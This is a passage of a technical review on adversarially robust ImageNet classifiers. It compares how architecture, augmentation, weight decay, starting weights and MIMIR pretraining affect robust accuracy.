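Similarity between generated images and test images does not by itself show that a robustness score is inflated. A generator trained only on the training set would produce equally close neighbors for a new test set drawn from the same source, so the gain in robustness should carry over. The 1% experiment also uses the test images to choose the training data, which ordinary training does not do. It shows that a few well-chosen images can account for much of the benefit on a particular test set, but it does not show that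 the rest of the benefit is an artifact. Inflation is a stronger concern when new test images come from a different source, which the generator may not cover, or when the generator learned from web images, which can include copies of the test set.

Pan and colleagues ask for revised evaluation protocols and more transparency. RobustBench notes which entries on its CIFAR-100 list used synthetic training images, but not how closely those images resemble the test set. For ImageNet, researchers could test directly whether this resemblance matters by removing the generated images closest to the validation set and retraining, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with CLIP's web data. They could also test whether the robustness carries over to new photographs collected after the generator's training data.

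## Architectural changes compared

A network's design gives little protection without adversarial training. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduces nearly all image classifiers trained without it to an accuracy below 0.1. With adversarial training, robust accuracy depends on the design, but most published networks also differ in augmentation, schedule or starting weights. Two research groups therefore kept the training nearly fixed and changed a ResNet-50 one part at a time. Each gained 9 to 10 points with little or no increase in size. Tests comparing convolution with attention are less conclusive.

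### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T

ConvNeXt was developed from a ResNet through a series of small changes. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) followed the same steps. They trained each intermediate network normally, then adversarially for 16 epochs with plain FGSM at 4/255. They measured robust accuracy on 1,000 images with APGD, and used ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2 to test robustness to unseen attacks.

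Croce and Hein first tried the main changes alone and in combination. ConvNeXt-T changes the stage ratio, the number of blocks in each of the four stages, from 3:4:6:3 to 3:3:9:3. A depth-wise convolution applies each filter to one channel instead of all of them. This needs fewer parameters, so they made the layers 1.5 times as wide.

| Change to ResNet-50 | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
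| None | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| Stage ratio | 62.0 | 27.5 | 18.5 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| Wider depth-wise convolutions | 63.0 | 28.5 | 19.6 |
| PatchStem | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| PatchStem and GELU | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| PatchStem, GELU and wider depth-wise convolutions | 64.6 | 35.0 | 38.2 |

Sampling error of about 1.4 points could readily explain the effect of each single change on ℓ∞ accuracy. GELU and the PatchStem together added 5.3 points, while GELU alone added 1.5 and the PatchStem alone lost 0.7, so testing each part only by itself would have missed most of the gain.

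The PatchStem also doubled accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. Croce and Hein suggest that it works like a reduction in dimension, because each filter sees only a small, separate group of inputs. For d inputs, the norms satisfy

$$\|x\|_\infty\le\|x\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|x\|_\infty$$

A perturbation's ℓ2 norm can be up to √d times its ℓ∞ norm, where d is the number of values. This factor is 388 for a whole 224×224 image but only 6.9 for the 48 values in a 4×4 patch, so processing patches separately might help training against ℓ∞ perturbations carry over better to ℓ2. However, separate patches can't be essential, since the ConvStem, whose filters overlap, later did even better under ℓ2 attacks.

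The next table starts from the last network above and adds the remaining steps one after another. An inverted bottleneck widens the middle of each block, whereas a ResNet narrows it. Layer Scale multiplies each channel of a block's output by a learned constant.

| Added change | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Modified ResNet-50 | 35.0 | 38.2 |
| + stage ratio | 35.5 | 39.3 |
| + inverted bottleneck | 33.3 | 28.9 |
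| + fewer activations and normalizations | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| + layer instead of batch normalization | 34.0 | 39.2 |
| + separate downsampling layers | 34.4 | 37.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T without Layer Scale | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9 | 29.5 |

Together, these steps raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 2.9 points and lowered it under ℓ2 attacks by 8.7 points. Two of them, adding the inverted bottleneck and removing activations and normalizations, lowered ℓ∞ accuracy when introduced, though each drop amounts to only about 20 images.

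Training for 100 epochs gave similar results. A ResNet-50 with GELU reached 36.7%, the modified ResNet-50 44.0% and ConvNeXt-T 46.2%. The attacks differed slightly. The modified ResNet and ConvNeXt-T suffered catastrophic overfitting under plain FGSM, so Croce and Hein raised the number of attack steps to as many as three for the modified ResNet and two for the other networks. Singh and colleagues gained only 0.7 points from a third step on a ConvNeXt-T, so the extra step probably explains little of the modified ResNet's 7.3-point gain. Most of ConvNeXt's advantage over a ResNet thus comes from the smooth activation, the stem and the wider depth-wise convolutions.

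### RobArch: one part at a time on 50,000 images

ShengYun Peng and colleagues ran a much larger search in *RobArch*, training more than 150 networks on ImageNet. They held most of them at about 26 million parameters, the size of a ResNet-50. To save compute, they used the 15-epoch fast recipe of Wong and colleagues and tested with 10-step PGD at 4/255. Testing on all 50,000 validation images reduced the sampling error to about 0.2 points. The table shows some of the changes they tested individually.

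| Change to ResNet-50 | Clean (%) | 10-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks per stage | 57.4 | 33.3 |
| 96 channels in the stem instead of 64 | 57.3 | 32.1 |
| PatchStem, 4×4 | 55.4 | 31.7 |
| Second downsampling moved from stem to first stage | 57.1 | 33.1 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 57.8 | 32.6 |
| SILU instead of ReLU | 58.2 | 34.1 |
| 7×7 filters in every block (76 million parameters) | 59.7 | 34.7 |
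| Inverted bottleneck, four times wider in the middle | 47.7 | 25.3 |
| One of three activations per block removed | 51.5–54.8 | 27.1–30.3 |
| Two of three activations per block removed | 44.2–51.0 | 22.2–28.2 |
| 3×3 filter in the stem | 38.9 | 0.6 |

These results weaken Liu and colleagues' explanation that Swin and ConvNeXt succeed because of a patch-based input layer, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalization layers. The PatchStem helped, but less than later downsampling. Larger filters helped but also tripled the number of parameters. Removing activations lowered robust accuracy in every combination, and Croce and Hein also saw a drop, though a smaller one. Only the claim about normalization got some support, since removing the first of the three batch-normalization layers in each block gained 1.2 points.

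The last row shows a weakness of the search. With a 3×3 or 5×5 filter in the stem, training overfitted to the one-step attack and robustness disappeared. But Singh and colleagues trained their ConvStem, which consists of 3×3 filters, with two attack steps, and it did very well under unseen attacks. A one-step search measures both how robust a design can become and how well it tolerates one-step training, so it can reject a good design only because one-step training fails on it.

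Peng and colleagues checked their fast-training results by retraining three networks with the longer, three-step recipe of Salman and colleagues. The networks ranked in the same order, and the gains were similar. From ResNet-50 to the final small network, PGD accuracy rose by 9.5 points under fast training, and AutoAttack accuracy rose by 9.2 points under the longer recipe. This supports the main result, though three networks are too few to confirm the results for all 150.

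### Depth, stem, squeeze-and-excitation and activation

In a second paper, *Robust Principles*, the group reduced its findings to a few rules. The first concerns the balance of width and depth. For a network with n stages, let Dᵢ be the number of blocks in stage i and Wᵢ the number of channels in its 3×3 convolutions. The width-depth ratio is

$$\rho=\frac{W_1/D_1+W_2/D_2+\dots+W_{n-1}/D_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

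The width-to-depth ratio is a stage's number of channels divided by its number of blocks, averaged over the first three stages. It leaves out the last stage, where less capacity improves robustness. A ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels and 3, 4 and 6 blocks in those stages, so its ratio is 32. Among randomly sampled networks, the most robust had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. The redesigned ResNet-50 has 36, 72 and 140 channels and 5, 8 and 13 blocks, which gives a ratio of 9.

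Making a network deeper and narrower improves robustness only up to a point. In the *RobArch* search, a network of the same size with 8, 12, 20 and 2 blocks still reached 33.2% robust accuracy. With 10, 16, 26 and 2 blocks, clean accuracy jumped to 61.4% but robust accuracy fell to 27.2% at 4/255 and 5.7% at 8/255, which is a clear case of catastrophic overfitting. However, a network twice as deep as that one reached 31.3%, so the limit may depend as much on the one-step attack as on depth.

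The second rule is to prefer a convolutional stem that downsamples later. In *Robust Principles*, reducing the stride of 4×4 filters from 4 to 1, which makes them overlap, raised robust accuracy steadily from 31.7% to 33.2%. A smaller stride also leaves larger feature maps for the next layers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of overlap and resolution. In *RobArch*, just deleting the max-pooling layer that halves the resolution in the ResNet stem gained 2.4 points, nearly as much as moving the downsampling, so resolution may be the main cause. Both changes add computation but no parameters, and the comparisons did not hold computation fixed.

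Squeeze-and-excitation (SE) is a small add-on to each block. It averages every channel over the whole image, passes the averages through a small network, and multiplies each channel by the resulting weight. The network's middle layer has 1/r as many units as there are channels, and Peng and colleagues used r = 4. The last rule is to use SiLU, one of the smooth activations that had already improved results for Xie and colleagues.

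The next table shows the results of adding the changes to a ResNet-50 one after another, at nearly constant model size. Each row is the average of three training runs, each tested three times. The PGD figures have standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.31 points, so the effect of every step is well above the noise.

| Network | Clean (%) | 10-step PGD (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.1 | 30.6 | |
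| + depth and width | 57.9 | 33.9 | 3.3 |
| + convolutional stem | 58.0 | 34.9 | 1.0 |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 60.2 | 36.4 | 1.5 |
| + SILU | 62.0 | 39.7 | 3.2 |

The stem added only 1.0 point here, although later downsampling alone had added about 2.5 points to a plain ResNet-50. Some of the gains therefore overlap, unlike those from the PatchStem and GELU. Also using SiLU inside the SE blocks lowered robust accuracy by 1.2 points.

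For the medium network, extra depth raised robust accuracy more than extra width or larger filters. For the large one, extra width worked best and 7×7 filters did worst. Peng and colleagues then trained the final networks with Salman and colleagues' recipe. The table compares these networks with ordinary ResNets trained the same way and with the XCiTs.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
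|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 63.9 | 35.0 |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | 72.3 | 41.8 |
| RobArch-S | 26 | 70.2 | 44.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 67.1 | 39.8 |
| XCiT-M12 | 46 | 74.0 | 45.2 |
| RobArch-M | 46 | 71.9 | 46.3 |
| Wide-ResNet-101-2 | 127 | 69.3 | 42.0 |
| XCiT-L12 | 104 | 73.8 | 47.6 |
| RobArch-L | 104 | 73.4 | 48.9 |

The gains of 6 to 9 points over the ResNets are good evidence for the design, because the training was the same. *Robust Principles* reports identical scores under different names, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The 1.3-point lead of RobArch-L over XCiT-L12 is weaker evidence, because it amounts to 67 images and the two networks were trained with different attacks, optimizers and schedules. RobArch-L also does worse than XCiT-L12 on unseen attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that its accuracy is 39.5% under ℓ2 attacks and 14.7% under ℓ1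 attacks, about 10 and 9 points lower.

### Agreement and disagreement with CIFAR-10

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 1,200 residual networks on CIFAR-10 and two other small datasets. They found that deep, narrow networks with a reduced last stage are more robust than wide, shallow ones that use the same amount of computation. Robust accuracy peaked when the ratio of total blocks to the sum of the stages' width multipliers was 7 to 3, and fell quickly beyond that. Inverted bottlenecks had no advantage at any size.

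The two groups disagree about SE. In the tests of Huang and colleagues, standard SE with r = 16 lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points, and it helped only after they added a shortcut around it. *Robust Principles* attributes this loss to the choice of r. But in its own CIFAR-10 test, SE with r = 16 gained 0.5 points under AutoAttack, and losses appeared only at 32 and above, so the value of r can't be the whole explanation. The two groups also used different blocks and training settings.

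Huang and colleagues found that smooth activations helped little under basic adversarial training but clearly helped under a more advanced recipe. They also had to exempt batch normalization's learned scale and offset from weight decay, a practice Peng and colleagues regard as standard.

The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that good design matters less as networks and datasets grow. With 1 million generated images, the rules of *Robust Principles* added 3.5 points to a WRN-28-10 and 1.3 to the much larger WRN-70-16. With 50 million images, they added only 0.4 to the WRN-70-16.

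### Convolution against attention

Comparing two architectures under the same training recipe is informative only if the recipe suits both. Peng and colleagues also applied the fast recipe to Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, which reached 18.5% and 10.5% accuracy under 10-step PGD, far below the ResNet-50's 30.4%. They point to the optimizer and learning rate, since researchers usually train such networks with AdamW and very small learning rates. With the XCiT recipe, ConvNeXt-T reached 44.4% under the stronger AutoAttack.

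The table collects the earlier comparisons, with accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on the *RobustBench* images.

| Comparison | Convolution | Attention | Same training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | ResNet-50 with GELU, 35.5 | ViT-S, 36.6 | Only epochs and attack |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T, 44.4 | XCiT-S12, 41.8 | Yes, tuned on XCiT |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T, 44.4 | ViT-S, 37.9 | Yes, tuned on XCiT |
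| Liu and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B, 55.8 | Swin-B, 56.2 | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | ConvNeXt-L, 58.5 | Swin-L, 59.6 | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem, 49.5 | ViT-S with ConvStem, 48.1 | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem, 56.1 | ViT-B with ConvStem, 54.7 | Yes |

Secondary sources sometimes misreport training settings. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists 50 epochs and two attack steps for the ConvNeXt-B of Liu and colleagues, but they trained it for 300 epochs with three attack steps.

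Under matched training, ConvNeXt beat the plain ViTs and XCiT, while Swin matched or slightly beat ConvNeXt. Swin and ConvNeXt both reduce resolution in stages, so these results suggest that staged reduction matters more than the choice between convolution and attention.

Singh and colleagues provide the closest test of this idea. Their Isotropic ConvNeXt-S is in effect a ViT with depth-wise convolutions instead of attention. Comparing it with ViT-S shows the effect of attention, and comparing it with ConvNeXt-T shows roughly the effect of the staged design. The table gives ℓ∞ accuracy in percent.

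| Training | Stem | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, 50 epochs | Patch | 37.1 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| Random weights, 50 epochs | Conv | 37.6 | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| Clean initialization, heavy augmentation, 300 epochs | Patch | 48.6 | 44.2 | 44.0 |
| Clean initialization, heavy augmentation, 300 epochs | Conv | 49.5 | 45.9 | 48.1 |

Attention made almost no difference with a PatchStem, and added 0.9 and 2.2 points with a ConvStem. The staged design added between 3.6 and 5.4 points in all four settings, although ConvNeXt-T also starts from smaller patches and is somewhat larger. Attention also doesn't explain resistance to unseen attacks at this size. After the longer training with a ConvStem, the isotropic ConvNeXt came within about a point of the ViT-S under both ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. At base size, the ViT-B was clearly more robust than ConvNeXt-B to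 both, but Singh and colleagues trained no isotropic ConvNeXt of that size to test whether attention was the reason.

### ViT and ConvNeXt in AdvXL

ConvNeXt's lead over ViT reversed at larger scale. The AdvXL group trained both architectures with its two-stage recipe and measured their accuracy under 20-step PGD. On ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B reached 54.2% and ViT-B 52.5%. With LAION-400M added, ViT-L reached 62.2% and ConvNeXt-L 58.5%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, the AdvXL paper, concludes that ConvNeXt's advantage diminishes as scale increases.

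The recipe was the same within each pair, but model size, dataset and training length changed between pairs. The group lists no ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet alone and no ConvNeXt-B trained on LAION, so nobody can tell which of the three changes reversed the order.

ViT-L is also larger than ConvNeXt-L, with about 300 million parameters compared to 198 million, whereas the two base models are almost equal in size. Size probably explains only part of the 3.7-point gap, since moving from ViT-B to ViT-L, which is roughly 3.5 times larger, gained only 2.2 points when training on ImageNet. Size could matter more when training on web data.

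The small training images, which had ruled out Swin, may also have hurt ConvNeXt's performance. At that size, its last stage has only a 3×3 map, smaller than its 7×7 filters, while ViT keeps a 7×7 grid throughout. ConvNeXt-B still came out ahead despite the same problem, but the LAION run used ten times as many small images and no more full-size ones.

For networks of up to about 200 million parameters trained on ImageNet, attention isn't needed for high ℓ∞ robustness and gives no consistent advantage. The stem, activation and staged design have larger and better-tested effects. For web-scale training, the only direct comparison favors ViT, but it can't separate the effect of attention from the effects of model size and image resolution. Comparing a ViT and a ConvNeXt of equal size, both trained on the same web images at full resolution, would give a much clearer answer.

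## Augmentation, schedules and starting weights compared

The recipes differ more in training settings than in architecture. Debenedetti and colleagues removed heavy augmentation and raised weight decay tenfold, whereas Liu and colleagues kept most of the heavy augmentation and set weight decay to zero. The table compares the main recipes at 4/255, all of which use only ImageNet's 1.28 million images for adversarial training. Two rows come from *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which first trains a vision transformer to reconstruct attacked images from a quarter of their patches. Robust accuracy is the AutoAttack score on the *RobustBench* images.

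| Recipe | Network | Epochs | Attack steps | Augmentation | Starting weights | Weight decay | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 90 | 3 | Light | Random | 0.0001 | 35.0 |
| Bai and colleagues | ViT-S | 100 | 1 | Heavy, phased in | Random | 0.05 | 36.6 |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | XCiT-S12 | 110 | 1 | Light | Random | 0.5 | 41.8 |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-S | 300 | 2 | Heavy | Normal training | 0.05 | 44.0 |
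| Xu and colleagues | ViT-S | 300 | 2 | Heavy | Reconstruction | 0.05 | 46.1 |
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 300 | 2 | Heavy | Normal training | 0.05 | 49.5 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | ViT-B | 300 | 2 | Heavy | Random | 0.3 | 53.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | ViT-B | 300 | 2 | Heavy | Reconstruction | 0.05 | 54.3 |
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 250 | 2 | Heavy | Normal training | 0.05 | 56.1 |
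| Liu and colleagues | Swin-B | 300 | 3 | Heavy, no CutMix | Random | 0 | 56.2 |

Most rows differ in several columns, so the scores alone can't show which setting matters. The two ViT-S networks trained for 300 epochs are the closest match. They differ mainly in their starting weights, and their scores are 2.1 points apart. The ResNet-50's tiny weight decay isn't comparable with the others because its learning rate was at least 100 times higher.

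Random variation between training runs seems to be small. When Xu and colleagues trained a ViT-S three times on ImageNet, its accuracy under PGD had a standard deviation of 0.08 points. The choice of 5,000 test images adds more uncertainty than that.

### What CIFAR-10 had taught

Advice on most of these settings came from experiments on CIFAR-10. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter described robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on training images after a certain point in training but falls on new ones. The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that did best on held-out images.

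ImageNet networks can overfit in this way too. Xie and colleagues' ReLU ResNet-50, for example, became less robust when they doubled its training schedule. Longer training helped with heavy augmentation and normally trained starting weights. All six small networks gained 2.0 to 5.7 points when Singh and colleagues extended their training from 50 to 300 epochs. Mo and colleagues had concluded from smaller datasets that longer training doesn't improve robustness, but that does not hold here.

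Singh and colleagues also kept the best checkpoint instead of the last. They chose it on 4,000 images outside the test set, using a one-step attack for small networks. For larger networks, one step gave several checkpoints nearly the same score, so they used ten steps. They report results only for the chosen checkpoints, so the benefit of early stopping is unknown.

Two further studies covered regularization. According to Liu and colleagues, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found weight decay and label smoothing important, and *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) found a significant gain from averaging the weights.

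Neither label smoothing nor weight averaging has a measurable effect on ImageNet. With smoothing values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, Singh and colleagues' ViT-S with ConvStem scored 44.0%, 44.0% and 44.2%, and their ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem scored 47.4%, 47.5% and 47.3%. The largest difference for either model is about ten images. Weight averaging hardly helped in their experiments or in those of Liu and colleagues, perhaps because a cosine schedule already makes the last updates very small and leaves few fluctuations to average out.

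The finding on augmentation from *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) applies to ImageNet only under some conditions.

### Why heavy augmentation failed in some recipes

Heavy augmentation can make training fail, or training can succeed but produce a less robust network than light augmentation would. These problems seem to have different causes. The next table lists runs that used heavy augmentation at full strength from the start. The first score is under 5-step PGD and the others are under AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues measured theirs on 1,000 images.

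| Run | Starting weights | Attack steps | Learning-rate warm-up (epochs) | Total epochs | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, Bai and colleagues | Random | 1 | 5 | 100 | about 4 |
| ViT-S, Debenedetti and colleagues | Random | 1 | 10 | 110 | 32.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T, Debenedetti and colleagues | Random | 1 | 10 | 110 | collapsed |
| ViT-B, Rebuffi and colleagues | Random | 2 | 20 | 300 | 53.5 |
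| ViT-S, Liu and colleagues | Random | 3 | 5 | 300 | 43.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S, Liu and colleagues | Random | 3 | 5 | 300 | 54.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem, Singh and colleagues | Normal training | 1 | 10 | 50 | 46.4 |

A short warm-up can't be the main cause of the failures. ConvNeXt-T collapsed with a 10-epoch warm-up, while ConvNeXt-S trained well with only 5 epochs and the same peak learning rate. Warm-up may still help in borderline cases, such as the two one-step ViT-S runs.

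Network size doesn't explain the failures either, since the same 22-million-parameter ViT-S scored anywhere from 4% to 43.7%. Schedule length doesn't explain them either, at least when the collapse comes early. Bai and colleagues prevented their ViT-S from collapsing by changing the augmentation in only the first 10 epochs, when the learning rate is nearly the same whether the run lasts 100 epochs or 300.

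The number of attack steps fits the results better. Among the runs in the table that started from random weights, all the bad results came with one step and all the good ones with two or three. This is plausible because Debenedetti and colleagues found one-step attacks extremely ineffective on an XCiT-S12 trained with heavy augmentation. But Singh and colleagues, who normally used two steps, report a result that doesn't fit, in which a ConvNeXt trained from random weights with heavy augmentation failed. Their peak learning rate was twice that of the successful ConvNeXt-S run, which may be the reason. Training a ConvNeXt-T from random weights with one, two and three steps, and nothing else changed, would test whether the number of steps explains the results.

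Normally trained starting weights are the best-supported remedy. They allowed a ConvNeXt-T to train with heavy augmentation even under a single attack step.

Once training works, the benefit of heavy augmentation seems to depend on schedule length and architecture. It added about 2 points over light augmentation to a ConvNeXt-T trained for 50 epochs, but nothing to a ViT-S. RandAugment and Mixup together added 6.2 points to a Swin-S trained for 300 epochs. Xu and colleagues provide evidence from longer training on CIFAR-10. With a normal schedule, light augmentation gave their ViT-S the best accuracy, and phasing in heavy augmentation was only slightly better than using it at full strength. When they trained a ViT-B for 800 epochs, the order reversed:

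| Augmentation, ViT-B on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 89.9 | 60.3 |
| + CutMix and Mixup | 91.0 | 60.6 |
| + RandAugment | 90.2 | 62.8 |

The short and long runs used different networks, so schedule length may not be the only reason. The result still supports Singh and colleagues' view that transformers need long training to benefit from heavy augmentation. It is less clear which augmentation helps most, since RandAugment gave most of the gain here but Mixup gave most of it for Swin-S.

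### Weight decay: useful, harmful or irrelevant

Strong weight decay helped XCiT and slightly harmed Swin-S. Singh and colleagues concluded that varying weight decay around their default of 0.05 has no impact, although their tests at 0.5 went badly.

Part of the confusion comes from comparing the settings themselves. In AdamW, each update multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, and then takes the gradient step. Over a whole run, the fraction of the starting weights that carries over directly is about

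$$\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_t \eta_t\Big)$$

The exponent measures the total decay, which also depends on the number of updates and therefore on the batch size. A cosine schedule averages about half its peak learning rate. The XCiT run made about 275,000 updates at an average rate of 0.00025, so its learning rates add up to about 69. This sum is about 188 for the Swin-S run. For the 50-epoch runs of Singh and colleagues, with batches of 1,392 images, it is about 23.

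| Network | Augmentation | Starting weights | Weight decay | Total decay | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | Light | Random | 0.05 | 3.4 | 38.8 |
| XCiT-S12 | Light | Random | 0.5 | 34 | 41.8 |
| Swin-S | Heavy | Random | 0 | 0 | 55.4 |
| Swin-S | Heavy | Random | 0.05 | 9.4 | 54.4 |
| Swin-S | Heavy | Random | 0.1 | 19 | 53.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | Heavy | Normal training | 0.005 | 0.1 | 47.2 |
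| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | Heavy | Normal training | 0.05 | 1.2 | 47.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | Heavy | Normal training | 0.5 | 12 | 27.5 |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | Heavy | Normal training | 0.005 | 0.1 | 44.0 |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | Heavy | Normal training | 0.05 | 1.2 | 44.0 |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | Heavy | Normal training | 0.5 | 12 | 37.2 |

Changing weight decay from 0.005 to 0.05 seemed to make no difference because both settings are weak over such a short run. The sharp drop at 0.5 is harder to explain. The higher learning rate of these runs can't be the cause, since the larger batches meant fewer updates, and XCiT's weights decayed faster per epoch without harm.

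A more likely cause is that strong decay erased the starting weights. About a third of their original value carries over directly with a total decay of 1.2, but almost none does with 12. The network then has to learn nearly from scratch under heavy augmentation within 50 epochs, much like the ConvNeXt that failed from random weights. Repeating the run at a weight decay of 0.5 with light augmentation would show whether the augmentation or the loss of the starting weights caused the problem.

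The XCiT and Swin-S runs started from random weights, so they had no pretrained weights to lose. Their disagreement fits the explanation both groups gave, that heavy augmentation makes strong weight decay unnecessary. The harm to Swin-S is small in any case. Its score under 100-step PGD fell from 57.9% to 57.7% as weight decay increased, then to 56.3% when weight decay reached 0.1.

### What normally trained starting weights change

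Normally trained weights helped Singh and colleagues considerably in 50-epoch runs but barely helped Liu and colleagues after 300 epochs. The two results answer different questions, and a third comparison helps to connect them:

| Comparison | Network | Adversarial epochs | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random against ImageNet weights | ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 4.5 |
| Random against ImageNet weights | ViT-S | 50 | 7.3 |
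| Random against ImageNet weights | ViT-S | 100 | 2.3 |
| Random against ImageNet-21K weights | Swin-B | 300 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet against ImageNet-21K weights | ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet against ImageNet-21K weights | ConvNeXt-T | 300 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet against ImageNet-21K weights | ViT-B | 50 | −0.4 |

The last three rows show that the larger dataset adds nothing once the network has been trained normally on ImageNet. The first four suggest that starting from any normally trained weights helps less as adversarial training gets longer. The rows are not a controlled comparison, because the 100-epoch result comes from Xu and colleagues, who used heavy augmentation and a one-step attack. But the same pattern appears within a single experiment on Swin-B, where the early lead from ImageNet-21K weights had disappeared by epoch 300.

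Normal pretraining therefore seems to save adversarial training time without raising final robustness. Singh and colleagues did not test this directly by training their small networks from random weights for 300 epochs.

The learning rate can matter as much as the starting weights. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned with layer-wise decay, which multiplies the learning rate by a fixed factor for each layer further from the output. When they raised this factor from 0.75 to 0.85 on CaiT-S36, a transformer with 36 main layers, accuracy under PGD at 2/255 rose from 48.9% to 53.5%, and clean accuracy from 71.5% to 76.4%. The first layer learns at about 0.003% of the last layer's rate with a factor of 0.75, so it hardly changes, and at about 0.3% with a factor of 0.85. An unsuitable learning rate may also explain the poor result that Liu and colleagues got from CLIP weights.

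### MIMIR: learning to reconstruct attacked images

Xu and colleagues make the pretraining itself adversarial. They build on the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides most of an image and trains a network to fill it in. Their version needs no labels:

1. Hide 75% of the image's patches at random and keep the rest.
2. Perturb the visible patches with one PGD step that increases the reconstruction error, within a budget of 8/255.
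3. Pass only the visible patches through the encoder, which is the vision transformer to be trained.
4. Have a small decoder reconstruct the original, unattacked image from the encoder's output.

After 800 epochs of pretraining, the decoder is replaced with a classification layer and the whole network is trained adversarially with labels. Dropping three-quarters of the patches cuts the compute for each pretraining pass to about a quarter, so the 800 epochs take roughly 800 × 2 × ¼ = 400 units, compared with 900 for 300 epochs of two-step adversarial training.

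The pretraining loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal L=\|x-x_{\text{re}}\|^2+\lambda\, I(x+\delta;\,z)$$

Here x_re is the reconstruction, z is the encoder's output for the attacked image, and the squared error is averaged over pixels. I is mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity contains about another. The encoder's output z is meant to keep what is needed to rebuild the clean image and discard the perturbation. Mutual information is hard to estimate for images, so the group replaces it with a simpler measure of statistical dependence and sets λ to 0.00001.

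The theoretical case for the penalty uses an ordinary classifier F with K classes. Let p_e be the probability that F gives the attacked image and its reconstruction different labels. Then

$$I(x+\delta;z)\;\ge\;H\big(F(x+\delta)\big)-H_b(p_e)-p_e\log_2(K-1)$$

where H is the entropy of the labels and H_b that of a yes-or-no event with probability p_e. With ten equally likely classes, the right side falls from 3.3 bits at p_e = 0 to zero at p_e = 0.9. A low mutual information therefore forces p_e to be high, as it should be if the attack fools F and the reconstruction has removed the attack.

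The bound does not show that the encoder discards the right information. An encoder that ignores the image also satisfies it, because random guessing among ten classes gives p_e = 0.9, and only the reconstruction error rules out such an encoder. A second argument assumes that the image and the perturbation are independent, but an attack computed from the image depends on it. The support for the penalty is therefore experimental.

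In those experiments, most of the gain came from attacking the images during pretraining. On CIFAR-10, a ViT-T pretrained with plain MAE reached 42.3% accuracy under PGD after adversarial fine-tuning. Attacking the pretraining images raised this to 46.3%, and adding the penalty raised it to 47.6%. Ten attack steps in pretraining worked no better than one. Making the penalty 100 times stronger lowered accuracy to 43.2%.

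The next table gives the ImageNet results for ViT-S. "Fine-tuning" means the adversarial training with labels.

| Starting weights | Fine-tuning attack | Fine-tuning epochs | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | PGD, 1 step | 100 | 66.0 | 31.4 |
| Normal training | PGD, 1 step | 100 | 67.0 | 33.7 |
| MAE | PGD, 1 step | 100 | 70.0 | 35.6 |
| MAE on attacked images | PGD, 2 steps | 100 | 70.0 | 36.9 |
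| MIMIR | PGD, 1 step | 100 | 71.0 | 37.2 |
| MIMIR | PGD, 2 steps | 100 | 70.8 | 38.2 |
| MIMIR | APGD, 2 steps | 100 | 68.8 | 42.9 |
| MIMIR | APGD, 2 steps | 300 | 71.0 | 46.1 |

With identical fine-tuning, models starting from MIMIR weights scored 3.5 points higher than those starting from normally trained weights. The penalty accounts for 1.3 points under two-step PGD. Without it, the one-step run showed catastrophic overfitting and scored 19.3%. Changes to fine-tuning contributed more than pretraining did. Switching from PGD to APGD added 4.7 points, and the longer schedule added another 3.2.

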